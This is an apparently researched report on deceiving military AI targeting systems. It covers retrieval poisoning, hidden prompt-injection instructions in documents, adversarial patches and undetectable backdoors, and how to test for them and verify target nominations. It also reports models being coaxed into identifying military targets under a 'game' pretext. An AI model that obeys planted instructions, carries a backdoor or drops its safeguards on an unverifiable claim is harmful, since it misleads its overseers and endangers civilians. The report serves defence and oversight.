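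War on the Rocks warns that military planners have come to depend on social media and online news just as AI agents are flooding both with synthetic content. Software that writes text makes it easy to disguise copies of one report as separate reports, because each copy can have different wording, a different supposed author and a matching picture. A test for identical wording won't find these copies, so the deployer has to establish who saw the reported soldiers, which is often impossible with an anonymous post.

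Communications data can mislead even when it comes from real devices. The phone metadata that Lavender, the Israeli risk-scoring system, reportedly uses shows contact or presence but not the reason for it. Even without deception, a rule that counts fighters' phones in a building could flag a hospital treating wounded fighters as a headquarters. A deceiver could create the same pattern while the phones, network and software all worked correctly, by bringing phones to a building or having a listed number call someone who has no connection with the fighting.

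Armies have fooled this kind of analysis before. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to find North Vietnamese supply routes from sensor data collected in the jungles of Laos. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the project as expensive, at best mildly successful, and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". Modern systems compare many more sources, so a deceiver has to keep false information consistent across more of them. But modern systems can also be worse at showing an analyst which source caused an alert.

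### Text that misleads a language model

Albergotti writes that Maven uses language models to scan and summarise documents. Such a system generally uses retrieval rather than training the model on each new report. When an analyst asks what a building is for, search software scores stored passages by how closely they match the question and passes the best few to the model, which writes an answer from them. A deceiver can therefore change the answer by planting a passage that the search will select, without poisoning the model's training data.

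For this to work, the search has to select the planted passage and the model has to believe it:

P(false answer) = P(selected) × P(believed, if selected)

If a false document has an 80 per cent chance of being retrieved and, once retrieved, a 90 per cent chance of misleading the model, the attack succeeds 72 per cent of the time. The number of genuine documents in the database matters little unless they match the question better than the false ones. If the model receives five passages, the attacker has to supply some of those five, whether the database holds a thousand documents or two million.

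In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false passages for each chosen question to databases containing millions of texts, and the models gave the attackers' answer about 90 per cent of the time. The questions tested general knowledge, and the attackers knew them in advance. A deceiver can't know an analyst's exact wording, but could easily guess a question such as "What is this building used for?" Getting the passages into a military collection would be harder, though publishing them may be enough if the collection includes web pages and social media.

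A planted document can also contain an instruction, such as an order to leave a certain address out of the summary. A language model receives the analyst's request and the document as one sequence of text, and it may follow the planted instruction as if it came from the analyst. The instruction can be invisible to people, for example if it is in white letters on a white page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to carry out a harmful hidden instruction without revealing it to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least resistant.

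Even the lower rate isn't reassuring when the deceiver can keep trying. If each of 200 planted documents had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The competition tested models that use software tools, write code or operate a computer, so its rates may not carry over to intelligence summaries. Published defences are also weaker than their first results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 defences against hidden instructions and similar tricks, and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

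A filter that looks for instructions will not catch false statements. "Ignore the school" looks suspicious in an intelligence file, but "the school moved out in 2024" looks like ordinary reporting. Only comparing that statement with another source can show that it is false. A summary makes the comparison harder when it omits who wrote the passage and when.

These weaknesses complicate the argument that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti points out that AI can take in far more information than people can, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is a good reason to let a model search widely for evidence against striking a target, since a model that had read only the DIA's database would probably have repeated the old label in fluent English. But a model that searches the internet will also read whatever a deceiver has put there.

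In tests by the company Vals AI, about half of the commercial models would immediately identify military targets when asked, and almost all would do so if told it was for a game (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). The tests measured willingness to answer, not accuracy, but they bear on reliability because many of the models changed their behavior in response to a claim they couldn't verify. An officer who gets a confident answer from such a model shouldn't assume that it has enough evidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also stresses that language models produce probabilistic outputs, which a military process can quickly turn into decisions.

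### Data corruption as a strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that corrupting data could become a military strategy now that AI analyses so much of it, and that this could also greatly affect how civilians use data. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting sophisticated decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Each of these countries could therefore both deploy military AI and try to deceive its opponents' systems.

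The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) calls for covert American operations to poison the training data of adversaries' AI. The strike on Minab shows that a wrong entry can survive for years in the records of the world's best-funded military, which gives a deceiver reason to think that a planted one might too. Neither the paper nor the strike shows that any state is poisoning an adversary's data.

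False data can also harm civilians, because they and armed forces use much of the same data. Ambulance crews use the same public maps that a targeting system might use, and merchant ships use the position broadcasts that someone falsified in 2020 and 2021. A map that falsely marks an ammunition store as a clinic can send a patient there. A deceiver who floods a messaging service with invented sightings also hides real calls for help.

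Armed forces may respond by giving less weight to public data, but such data can also protect civilians. The evidence that could have saved the school in Minab included its website, its social media accounts and commercial satellite images. Anyone could have faked the website and the accounts. If commanders learn to dismiss such evidence because deceivers often invent it, they will find it harder to recognize a real school.

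## Testing and hardening a model before use

Accurate records protect a school only if the model that analyses the images is also reliable. In 2024 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven with human analysts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly and the analysts 84 per cent. These were still the latest public figures in August 2026, and they do not measure how Maven performs when someone is trying to deceive it.

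*Benchmark II*, a report by Afina and Mannsperger for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes three kinds of test. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as its maker claims. Robustness testing uses inputs unlike the training data, such as a new season or a bombed street. Security testing checks resistance to deliberate attack. Each takes different expertise, and a model can pass one and fail the others. The steps below cover all three.

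### State which deceivers the test covers

A test result holds only for the kinds of deceiver that the testers imitated. Before testing, they should write down what each deceiver wants, what they can alter and how much they know about the model. One entry might be "Hide the launcher from a drone, using anything that fits on the truck, with access to the public model our detector was built from but not to our final version." Another might be "Get a clinic labelled as a command post, using a sheet on its roof." Each needs its own test, because success at hiding objects is poor evidence of success at creating false targets.

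At least one test should give the attacker full knowledge of the system, since a model or its design can leak. SABER is a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to give attackers different amounts of information and measure how much that information helps them.

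### Check where the data and the model came from

The developer should list every dataset and pretrained model, with its source and version. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can publish a doctored dataset under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. Their paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

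Digital signatures make such substitutions easier to catch. The supplier computes a short number from the file and signs that number with a secret key. Altering the file changes the number, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The main work is protecting the secret keys and replacing any that leak.

A valid signature shows that the supplier signed this file, but not that its contents are true. A dishonest contractor can sign a poisoned dataset, and a camera can sign a genuine picture of a truck carrying an adversarial patch. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. Their official advice is to combine these checks with input filtering, monitoring in use and a dedicated team that tests the system by attacking it.

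### Measure ordinary accuracy

Suppose a detector labels 3,000 test images without an error. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent images would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n images without an error, the limit is

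1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

One error in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. Even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the system would mislabel 100 of every 100,000 buildings it examined.

The upper limit on the error rate can be much higher than the number of test images suggests. If only 60 of the 3,000 images show hospitals, a perfect score on those 60 limits the error rate for hospitals to 4.9 per cent. If the 3,000 images are video frames from 30 clips, and the model gets either all or none of the frames in each clip right, the tester has only 30 independent samples and a limit of 9.5 per cent, even with a perfect score.

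The calculation also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. It puts no limit on the error rate from a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the samples. More samples of the same kind won't help, because the deceiver decides when the trigger appears. A deceiver who puts it on every launcher could suddenly raise the error rate for launchers from under 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent.

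### Choose defences and measure their cost

**Adversarial training** teaches the model with altered images as well as ordinary ones. The developer solves a "min-max" problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the set of model parameters, x an image, y its true label and L the loss. In the inner part, the deceiver looks for the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the loss is low even in this worst case. If the inner search takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

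Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as the model that adds up weighted pixels illustrates. If a certain pixel is typically 0.01 brighter than the midpoint between buses and launchers when the picture shows a launcher, and 0.01 darker when it shows a bus, it provides weak but real evidence of which is present. A deceiver who can change the pixel by 0.02 can turn it into equally strong evidence for the wrong answer, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. This makes the model harder to fool but leaves it with less evidence for classifying unaltered images.

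*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drawback in 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. The table covers two standard collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

| Collection and largest change per pixel | Hardened models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best unhardened model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
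| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | Most robust of 98 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps of 255 | Average of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy exists because the best unhardened models have better designs. The hardened models were on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate than unhardened models of the same or a similar design, depending on the collection and the type of attack. Accuracy under attack also depends on how strong the attack is. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one hardened ImageNet model was right 55.1 per cent of the time under one strong attack and 50.1 per cent under a stronger one.

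This may not be worthwhile for a camera feed that outsiders can't edit. The model would make more errors on unaltered images in everyday use, and the protection would only be against changes made by someone with access to the feed.

**Input filters** look for a patch and erase it before the detector sees the image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine filters and two certified defences on pictures of people in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Patches that hid people left the detectors with an average precision of 0.31, and the three best filters raised this to 0.76–0.77. One of them, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, in which time a drone camera would record 900 frames. PAD also did worse than many other defences against printed patches, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them, which hid them from the detector.

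Filters are also less effective against unfamiliar patterns. With a filter called SAC, precision was only 0.04 against a type of patch absent from its training data. Precision rose to 0.71 after the researchers retrained SAC on a wider collection that still didn't include that type.

**Certified defences** come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed. Suppose an image is 320 pixels wide and a patch can be at most 32 pixels wide. The system makes nine copies and blanks out a vertical strip 64 pixels wide in each, moving the strip 32 pixels at a time. Wherever the patch is, the strip in at least one copy covers all of it, so that copy is identical to the one the system would have made without the patch. If the detector finds a truck in all nine copies of the clean image, it will find the truck in at least one copy of the attacked image.

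The proof fails if the deceiver uses a wider patch or more patches than it allows for. Protecting against two patches in this example takes 36 copies, one for each pair of strips, and protecting against three takes 84. The system must also report a truck if it detects one in even a single copy, which makes false positives more likely, so the guarantee against hiding a truck does not extend to false targets.

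According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard, the first certified defence for detectors, reduced performance on unattacked images by less than 1 per cent. Its proof covers only attacks that hide objects, and it applies only to certain objects. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a single patch on each person, certified defences raised one detector's precision from 0.32 to about 0.69. The best filter reached 0.87 but offered no guarantee.

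**Different kinds of sensor** also make deception harder, especially if more than one can identify the object, but they add expense, weight and power use. Testers should attack all the sensors together. SABER's ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, its drone has colour and thermal cameras, and DARPA told bidders that attackers would have to consider effects on several sensors.

### Attack the model with methods adapted to its defences

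An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to get round it. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes by putting patches on car roofs in images from a fixed camera above a street and measuring the detector's average confidence that each car was there. Their own defence, also called ARMOR, blacks out the background in some training images and puts random patches on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the cars themselves.

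| Detector | No patch | Patch made without knowing the defence | Patch made with inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Retrained on local images, with or without other published defences | 0.91–0.96 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The published defences gave some protection against an uninformed attacker but little or none against an informed one. ARMOR did much better, with an average confidence of 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.50. The team then varied the attack in five ways. The most effective change was to start the calculation from a random pattern instead of a patch that had fooled the original model, which lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48. A tester who had stopped at the first informed attack would have missed one that hides many of the cars.

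ARMOR also has drawbacks. On motion-blurred images with no patch, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a conventionally retrained detector. An early version, whose final training stage used only images with blacked-out backgrounds, produced many false positives, and its average precision on clean images fell to 0.64. Adding the original images back into the training raised it to 1.00. Testers should therefore measure both false positives and missed detections after adding any defence. The main test used only 63 images from one street, and all the attacks were designed to hide cars.

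Zheng and colleagues also found that adapted attacks could substantially bypass existing filters. SAC failed easily. LGS erases areas where brightness changes sharply, so an attacker can beat it with a smoother patch. PAD held up well, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of calculating a gradient through the large model it contains. Wang and colleagues got a much worse result from PAD on aerial images. Their informed attacker designed the patch against the detector behind PAD, not PAD itself, but PAD still missed smooth patches and the detector's confidence fell to 0.30 or less. One failed attempt to adapt an attack to PAD therefore doesn't show that PAD is safe.

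The tester adapts an attack by calculating the patch against the detector and its defences together. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the tester can replace that step with a smooth approximation during the calculation. If a defence behaves randomly, the tester can average over many runs. The tester should also vary the starting pattern and the quantity that the attack minimises, and report the detector's worst result.

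Much of the software for testing and hardening models already exists. GARD, a DARPA programme on defences against deception, produced a virtual test range called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a public set of photographs of printed patches (DARPA, *GARD*). DARPA passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's Matt Turek called the defences "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures for their performance.

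### Scan for backdoors

TrojAI tested two ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's parameters. It is quick but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. For each label t, the software searches for the smallest pattern δ that turns many different images into t:

minimise over δ: average L(f(x + δ), t) + c × size(δ)

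where c sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. In an ordinary model, turning every vehicle into a "lorry" should take a large change. If a small white square does it, the model may contain a backdoor.

TrojAI's teams received clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. In two rounds, the best trigger-inversion scores for object detectors were 0.96 and 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are good, but they don't mean that a scan catches 96 or 93 per cent of backdoors. Backdoor detectors were also sensitive to how developers trained the models, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. A tester should first try the scanner on clean and backdoored versions of the deployer's own type of model.

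Attackers can make a backdoor harder to detect by accepting one that works less often. A trigger that works half the time would still be useful to someone with many vehicles to hide. In one round of tests on language models, the four best scanners had perfect scores when triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was little better than chance. But in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers typically lowered the scores by less than 0.05.

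Scanners also flag some clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut without having planted it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". An alarm is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, but it may reveal a fault that the developer should fix.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

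In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. Their theorem has two parts that rest on different assumptions.

One part concerns a tester who can run the model but not look inside it. A dishonest developer can turn any model f into a backdoored model f′ such that, for every efficient test T,

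| P(T accepts f) − P(T accepts f′) | ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the developer's secret key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures. The backdoored model checks whether fine details of each input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the deceiver's answer, and otherwise it gives the same answer as f. The developer can use the secret key to add a valid signature to any input, but a tester would have to forge one. If each guess had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance, a billion guesses a second for 100 years would have only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

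The other part concerns a tester who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple methods that begin with a layer of random numbers. The proof for the main construction assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. The developer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and cheats only in choosing the "random" numbers. A deployer can block this attack by training the model with its own random numbers.

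The theorem doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a military model, or that a backdoor in a modern detector can stay hidden from a tester who sees the detector's weights. It also doesn't show that a printed trigger would work. A signature stored in exact pixel values would probably not survive being photographed, so the deceiver might need access to the image file.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor that enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a tester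 may not have before the first attack.

Since a scan can miss a backdoor, a deployer may prefer to disable any backdoor without looking for it. Reese and colleagues say later work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that this can be practical. For example, suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x. The user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The result is f(x), but neither input contained the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, whatever x contains. Recognising a launcher is not a linear function, so this method can't be applied to it directly.

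TrojAI researchers tested more general methods on street-sign classifiers. The best of the three they compared corrected the model's internal values as it ran. Triggers then worked 7 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 96 per cent. Deleting suspicious weights left triggers working 24 per cent of the time and accuracy at 71 per cent. But the best method was trained on 288 example networks, half of them backdoored, and few deployers have such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, and that traditional detection methods cannot handle large language models because these models accept so many possible inputs.

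### Repeat the tests in the field

Laboratory tests usually give the attacker clean conditions and full control of the data. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Field tests can reveal dangers as well as provide reassurance. In Wang and colleagues' test, printed patches lowered the original detector's confidence to 0.01, compared with 0.14 for digital ones. ARMOR's confidence was 0.75 against the printed patches, but the attacker who made them didn't know the defence.

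In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER, a 24-month programme, in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. SABER's attackers may also target the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. DARPA plans to spend nine months on unmanned ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones.

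Contracts came later than that timetable might suggest. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. No exercise results appear to be public. SABER's published plans concern autonomous vehicles, so even good results would be weak evidence about software that recommends targets.

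Field runs are expensive, and a small number supports only weak conclusions. If a detector correctly identifies a disguised vehicle in all of 30 independent runs, its error rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Testers should use those runs for the attacks that worked best in the laboratory, and vary the height, light and weather.

### Retest after every update

An update changes the model's parameters, so earlier test results no longer apply. Testers should repeat the accuracy test, the adapted attacks and the backdoor scan, and include every attack that worked on an earlier version. They should also withhold some test images from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to them. TrojAI kept its test models on closed systems for this reason.

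The Pentagon has sped up its adoption of AI while losing people who could test it. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In January 2026 a new strategy required the department to adopt leading commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. A separate office for responsible AI began to draw up clearer testing procedures that spring, then lost staff too. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by 18 August the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three.

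Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently test general-purpose models on the scale required. Both are commentators who want Congress to fund more testing, but the staff cuts and missed deadlines support their conclusion. They also say the Pentagon relies on performance tests supplied by the companies that sell the models. Separate checks on whether software is safe to connect to a network can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up these checks but keep an independent test of whether the software does what its maker claims.

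Thirty days is enough to rerun existing software tests. At ten seconds each, one person could check the labels on 3,000 new images in little more than a working day. But thirty days is too short for a field exercise on SABER's nine-month timetable, so the deployer would have to rely on field results from an older version. If an attack that the old version resisted succeeds against the new one, the deployer should keep the old version in service until the developer fixes the fault.

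## Checking a target nomination before a strike

Even a model that has passed every test will produce mostly wrong flags if few of the buildings it examines are military. Suppose it searches a district of 10,000 buildings, of which 20 are in military use. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 (90 per cent) and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 9,980 (1 per cent). Only about 15 per cent of its flags are right, so somebody has to check each one before it is used to justify an attack.

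### What a second source adds

The obvious check is to ask another source. The table assumes that it is exactly as good as the detector.

| Buildings still under suspicion | Military | Not military | Chance that one is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings in the district | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the detector | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| Also flagged by an independent source | about 16 | about 1 | 94% |
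| Also flagged by a source that uses the same data | 18 | about 100 | 15% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if military ÷ chance of a flag if not)

Suppose 20 of 10,000 objects are targets, and each flag appears on 90 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of other objects. The odds that an object is a target start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499, and each independent flag multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. One flag raises the odds to 90 to 499, a probability of 15 per cent, and two raise them to 8,100 to 499, or 94 per cent. If the second flag is based on the same false data as the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 15 per cent, but an operator who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 94 per cent.

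Even a small overlap between the sources makes the second check much less reliable. If the second source repeats the first in one case out of ten and is independent in the other nine, about 11 false flags remain instead of 1, and the chance that a still-flagged building is military falls from 94 to 60 per cent.

The 94 per cent is also an average based on accidental errors, but a deceiver can pick a specific building. If someone gets a particular clinic flagged by both sources, the list grows from about 17 buildings to 18 and its accuracy falls only to 89 per cent. A commander reviewing past results would hardly notice the difference.

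A flag is more reliable in an area where more of the buildings are military. If one building in five is military, a building flagged once has a 96 per cent chance of being military. However, analysts usually get a figure like one in five from existing records, and if the second source relies on the same records, the operator has counted the same evidence twice.

### Tracing each record to an observation

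Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) restates the legal duty behind these checks, which is that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Suppose a warehouse became a clinic last spring and no one recorded the change. The system now nominates it as a weapons store and shows the reviewer four items in support.

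| Item on the screen | Date shown | Observation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Target database: "weapons store" | Last month | An analyst's note from six years ago |
| Detector: "military storage, 0.82" | Yesterday | Yesterday's satellite image |
| Written summary by a language model | Today | The same six-year-old note |
| Social media post about soldiers | Last week | Unknown |

For each item, the reviewer should ask who observed the fact, when, and how their report reached the screen. The date on a record often shows only when someone last edited or opened it. In this example, "last month" is when a clerk corrected the spelling of the street.

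Tracing the four items to their sources leaves two known observations and one anonymous claim. The note is too old to show current use. The image is recent, but it doesn't show what is stored under the roof, and the detector may have learned only that large sheds near military vehicles tend to be stores. If the developers took their training labels from the old target database, the detector isn't independent of that database either.

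### Looking for the clinic

The reviewer next gets an image taken after the nomination and opens the original file instead of the copy with the detector's box drawn on it. The reviewer then compares the image with roads and neighbouring buildings to check whether its recorded position is correct.

One image is rarely enough to check a building, because its status can depend on what people do in and around it. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of software for detecting temporary command centres that misidentifies a peaceful gathering because its training data didn't cover local religious customs. A school or outpatient clinic looks empty in an image taken at night. The reviewer needs images from different times of day and help from someone who knows how people in that town live.

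Signs of civilian use include a separate public entrance, ambulances, a morning queue and playground markings. A software report of no civilians nearby is weak evidence that there are none. Bruun and Bo point out that a model trained on few pictures of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them. One would expect to see people in wheelchairs outside a clinic.

The check against the no-strike list should cover the position, the surrounding area (coordinates may be off by a street) and every name the site has had. A match stops the process until someone has explained it. If there is no match, the reviewer should find out when the list was last updated for that district. In our clinic example, that was before last spring, so the missing entry is no evidence that the site is unprotected.

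Someone other than the person who made the nomination should then try to prove it wrong by asking what they would expect to find if the building were a clinic. They might look for a telephone number, a health ministry listing or patients' posts. Suppose this search finds clear signs of civilian use at 60 per cent of civilian sites and 2 per cent of military ones. Finding such signs would divide the odds that the building is military by 30, so if two independent sources had put the probability at 94 per cent, it would fall to 35 per cent. Finding none would raise it only to 97 or 98 per cent. Without the search, the reviewer would leave the estimate at 94 per cent in both cases.

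Troops can fake signs of civilian use, which would raise the 2 per cent. That possibility is a reason to investigate such a sign, but not to ignore it.

### A source of a different kind

On 17 July 2026, three members of the US House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The House markup of the annual defence bill is looser. It would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports target development or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

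Requiring a non-AI source is useful, but such a source may not be independent of the nomination. An officer who looks up the warehouse in the old database has consulted a non-AI source and learned nothing new. The rule would work better if it required a source that shares no observation with the nomination and shows what the building is used for. A radar image would not meet the second condition, because it would confirm only that the warehouse is there. A person who has been inside recently would meet both conditions, and an intercepted conversation about the contents might too, unless someone staged it.

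### When to stop

A reviewer under pressure will find it easier to stop if the conditions are written down beforehand. For a building, the check should end without a strike, at least for now, if any of these is true:

- Every identification of the site as military goes back to a single observation, or to one that nobody can trace.
- Nobody has observed the military use recently enough to rule out a change.
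- A sign of civilian use, or a match on the no-strike list, remains unexplained.
- The reviewer's own reading of the original image differs from the software's label.
- Time runs out before someone has finished the checks.

The last condition will meet the most resistance. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a faster method can't then use the shortage of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. A warehouse will normally still be there the next day, so the strike can wait. Some targets can't wait, such as a launcher preparing to fire, but the launcher's visible activity is itself strong evidence.

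Checking targets mostly takes staff time. If each check took one person half an hour, keeping up with the first-day pace of the war with Iran, one target every 86 seconds, would take 21 people at any moment, or 63 across three shifts. That is a lot for a targeting cell of 20, but not for an armed force that has given its targeting software to more than 100,000 users. For targets chosen before a war, staff can do most of the checking in advance and repeat only the parts that go out of date.

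An autonomous weapon gives its users no nomination to check after launch. Bruun and Bo conclude that users must exercise control before launch, for instance by using the weapon only against clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

### Do people catch a wrong recommendation?

All these checks rely on the reviewer to disagree with the software when the evidence contradicts it. Experiments on whether people do this have had mixed results, and few have involved soldiers.

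In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. Cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of these rounds, compared with 23 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries.

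Those percentages include changes that corrected a wrong answer, as well as rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted half of all first answers, however skilled the person was. If it is also true that nobody changed an answer the advice had confirmed, cadets changed their answers in about 28 per cent of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them, and civilians in 46 per cent.

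Kahn and colleagues see signs that military education helps people to judge AI advice. A simpler possibility is that the cadets had less need of advice because they were better at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI.

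An earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), is more worrying. Participants tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and a robot then disagreed with them at random. They reversed their judgement in most of these cases, although the robot's disagreement carried no information.

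*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions, reports that when the AI attached a wrong label, tutors made the wrong choice 66 per cent of the time and online participants 75.5 per cent. Both groups did better with no AI suggestion. The tutors' expertise helped, but not much. If military reviewers approved every true flag, and false ones at the tutors' rate, they would approve 18 military and 66 harmless buildings out of the 118 flagged. The chance that an approved target was military would rise from 15 to 21 per cent. Checking against an independent source as good as the detector would have raised it to 94 per cent.

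Average scores can hide this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, the kind that a system would pass to a person. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. The gain was 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the AI got right, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on the 76 that it got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

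The effect also may not show up in a test that counts only correct answers. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people worked through 20 cases with different kinds of AI help. Those who got no recommendation kept to a cautious standard of evidence, while those who got recommendations shifted their standard as they went along, although overall performance was the same. A reviewer may therefore start the week demanding two sources and end it accepting one.

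Some evidence suggests that professionals doing their own job are more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a machine's advice, and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who gain by finishing quickly. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly. But people who follow advice blindly seldom say so, and someone who distrusts a machine's morals may still trust its claim that a building is a weapons store.

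None of these experiments reproduces the real situation, in which a trained officer reviews the fortieth nomination of a shift from a system that has been right all day. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore check nominations less carefully as the detector improves.

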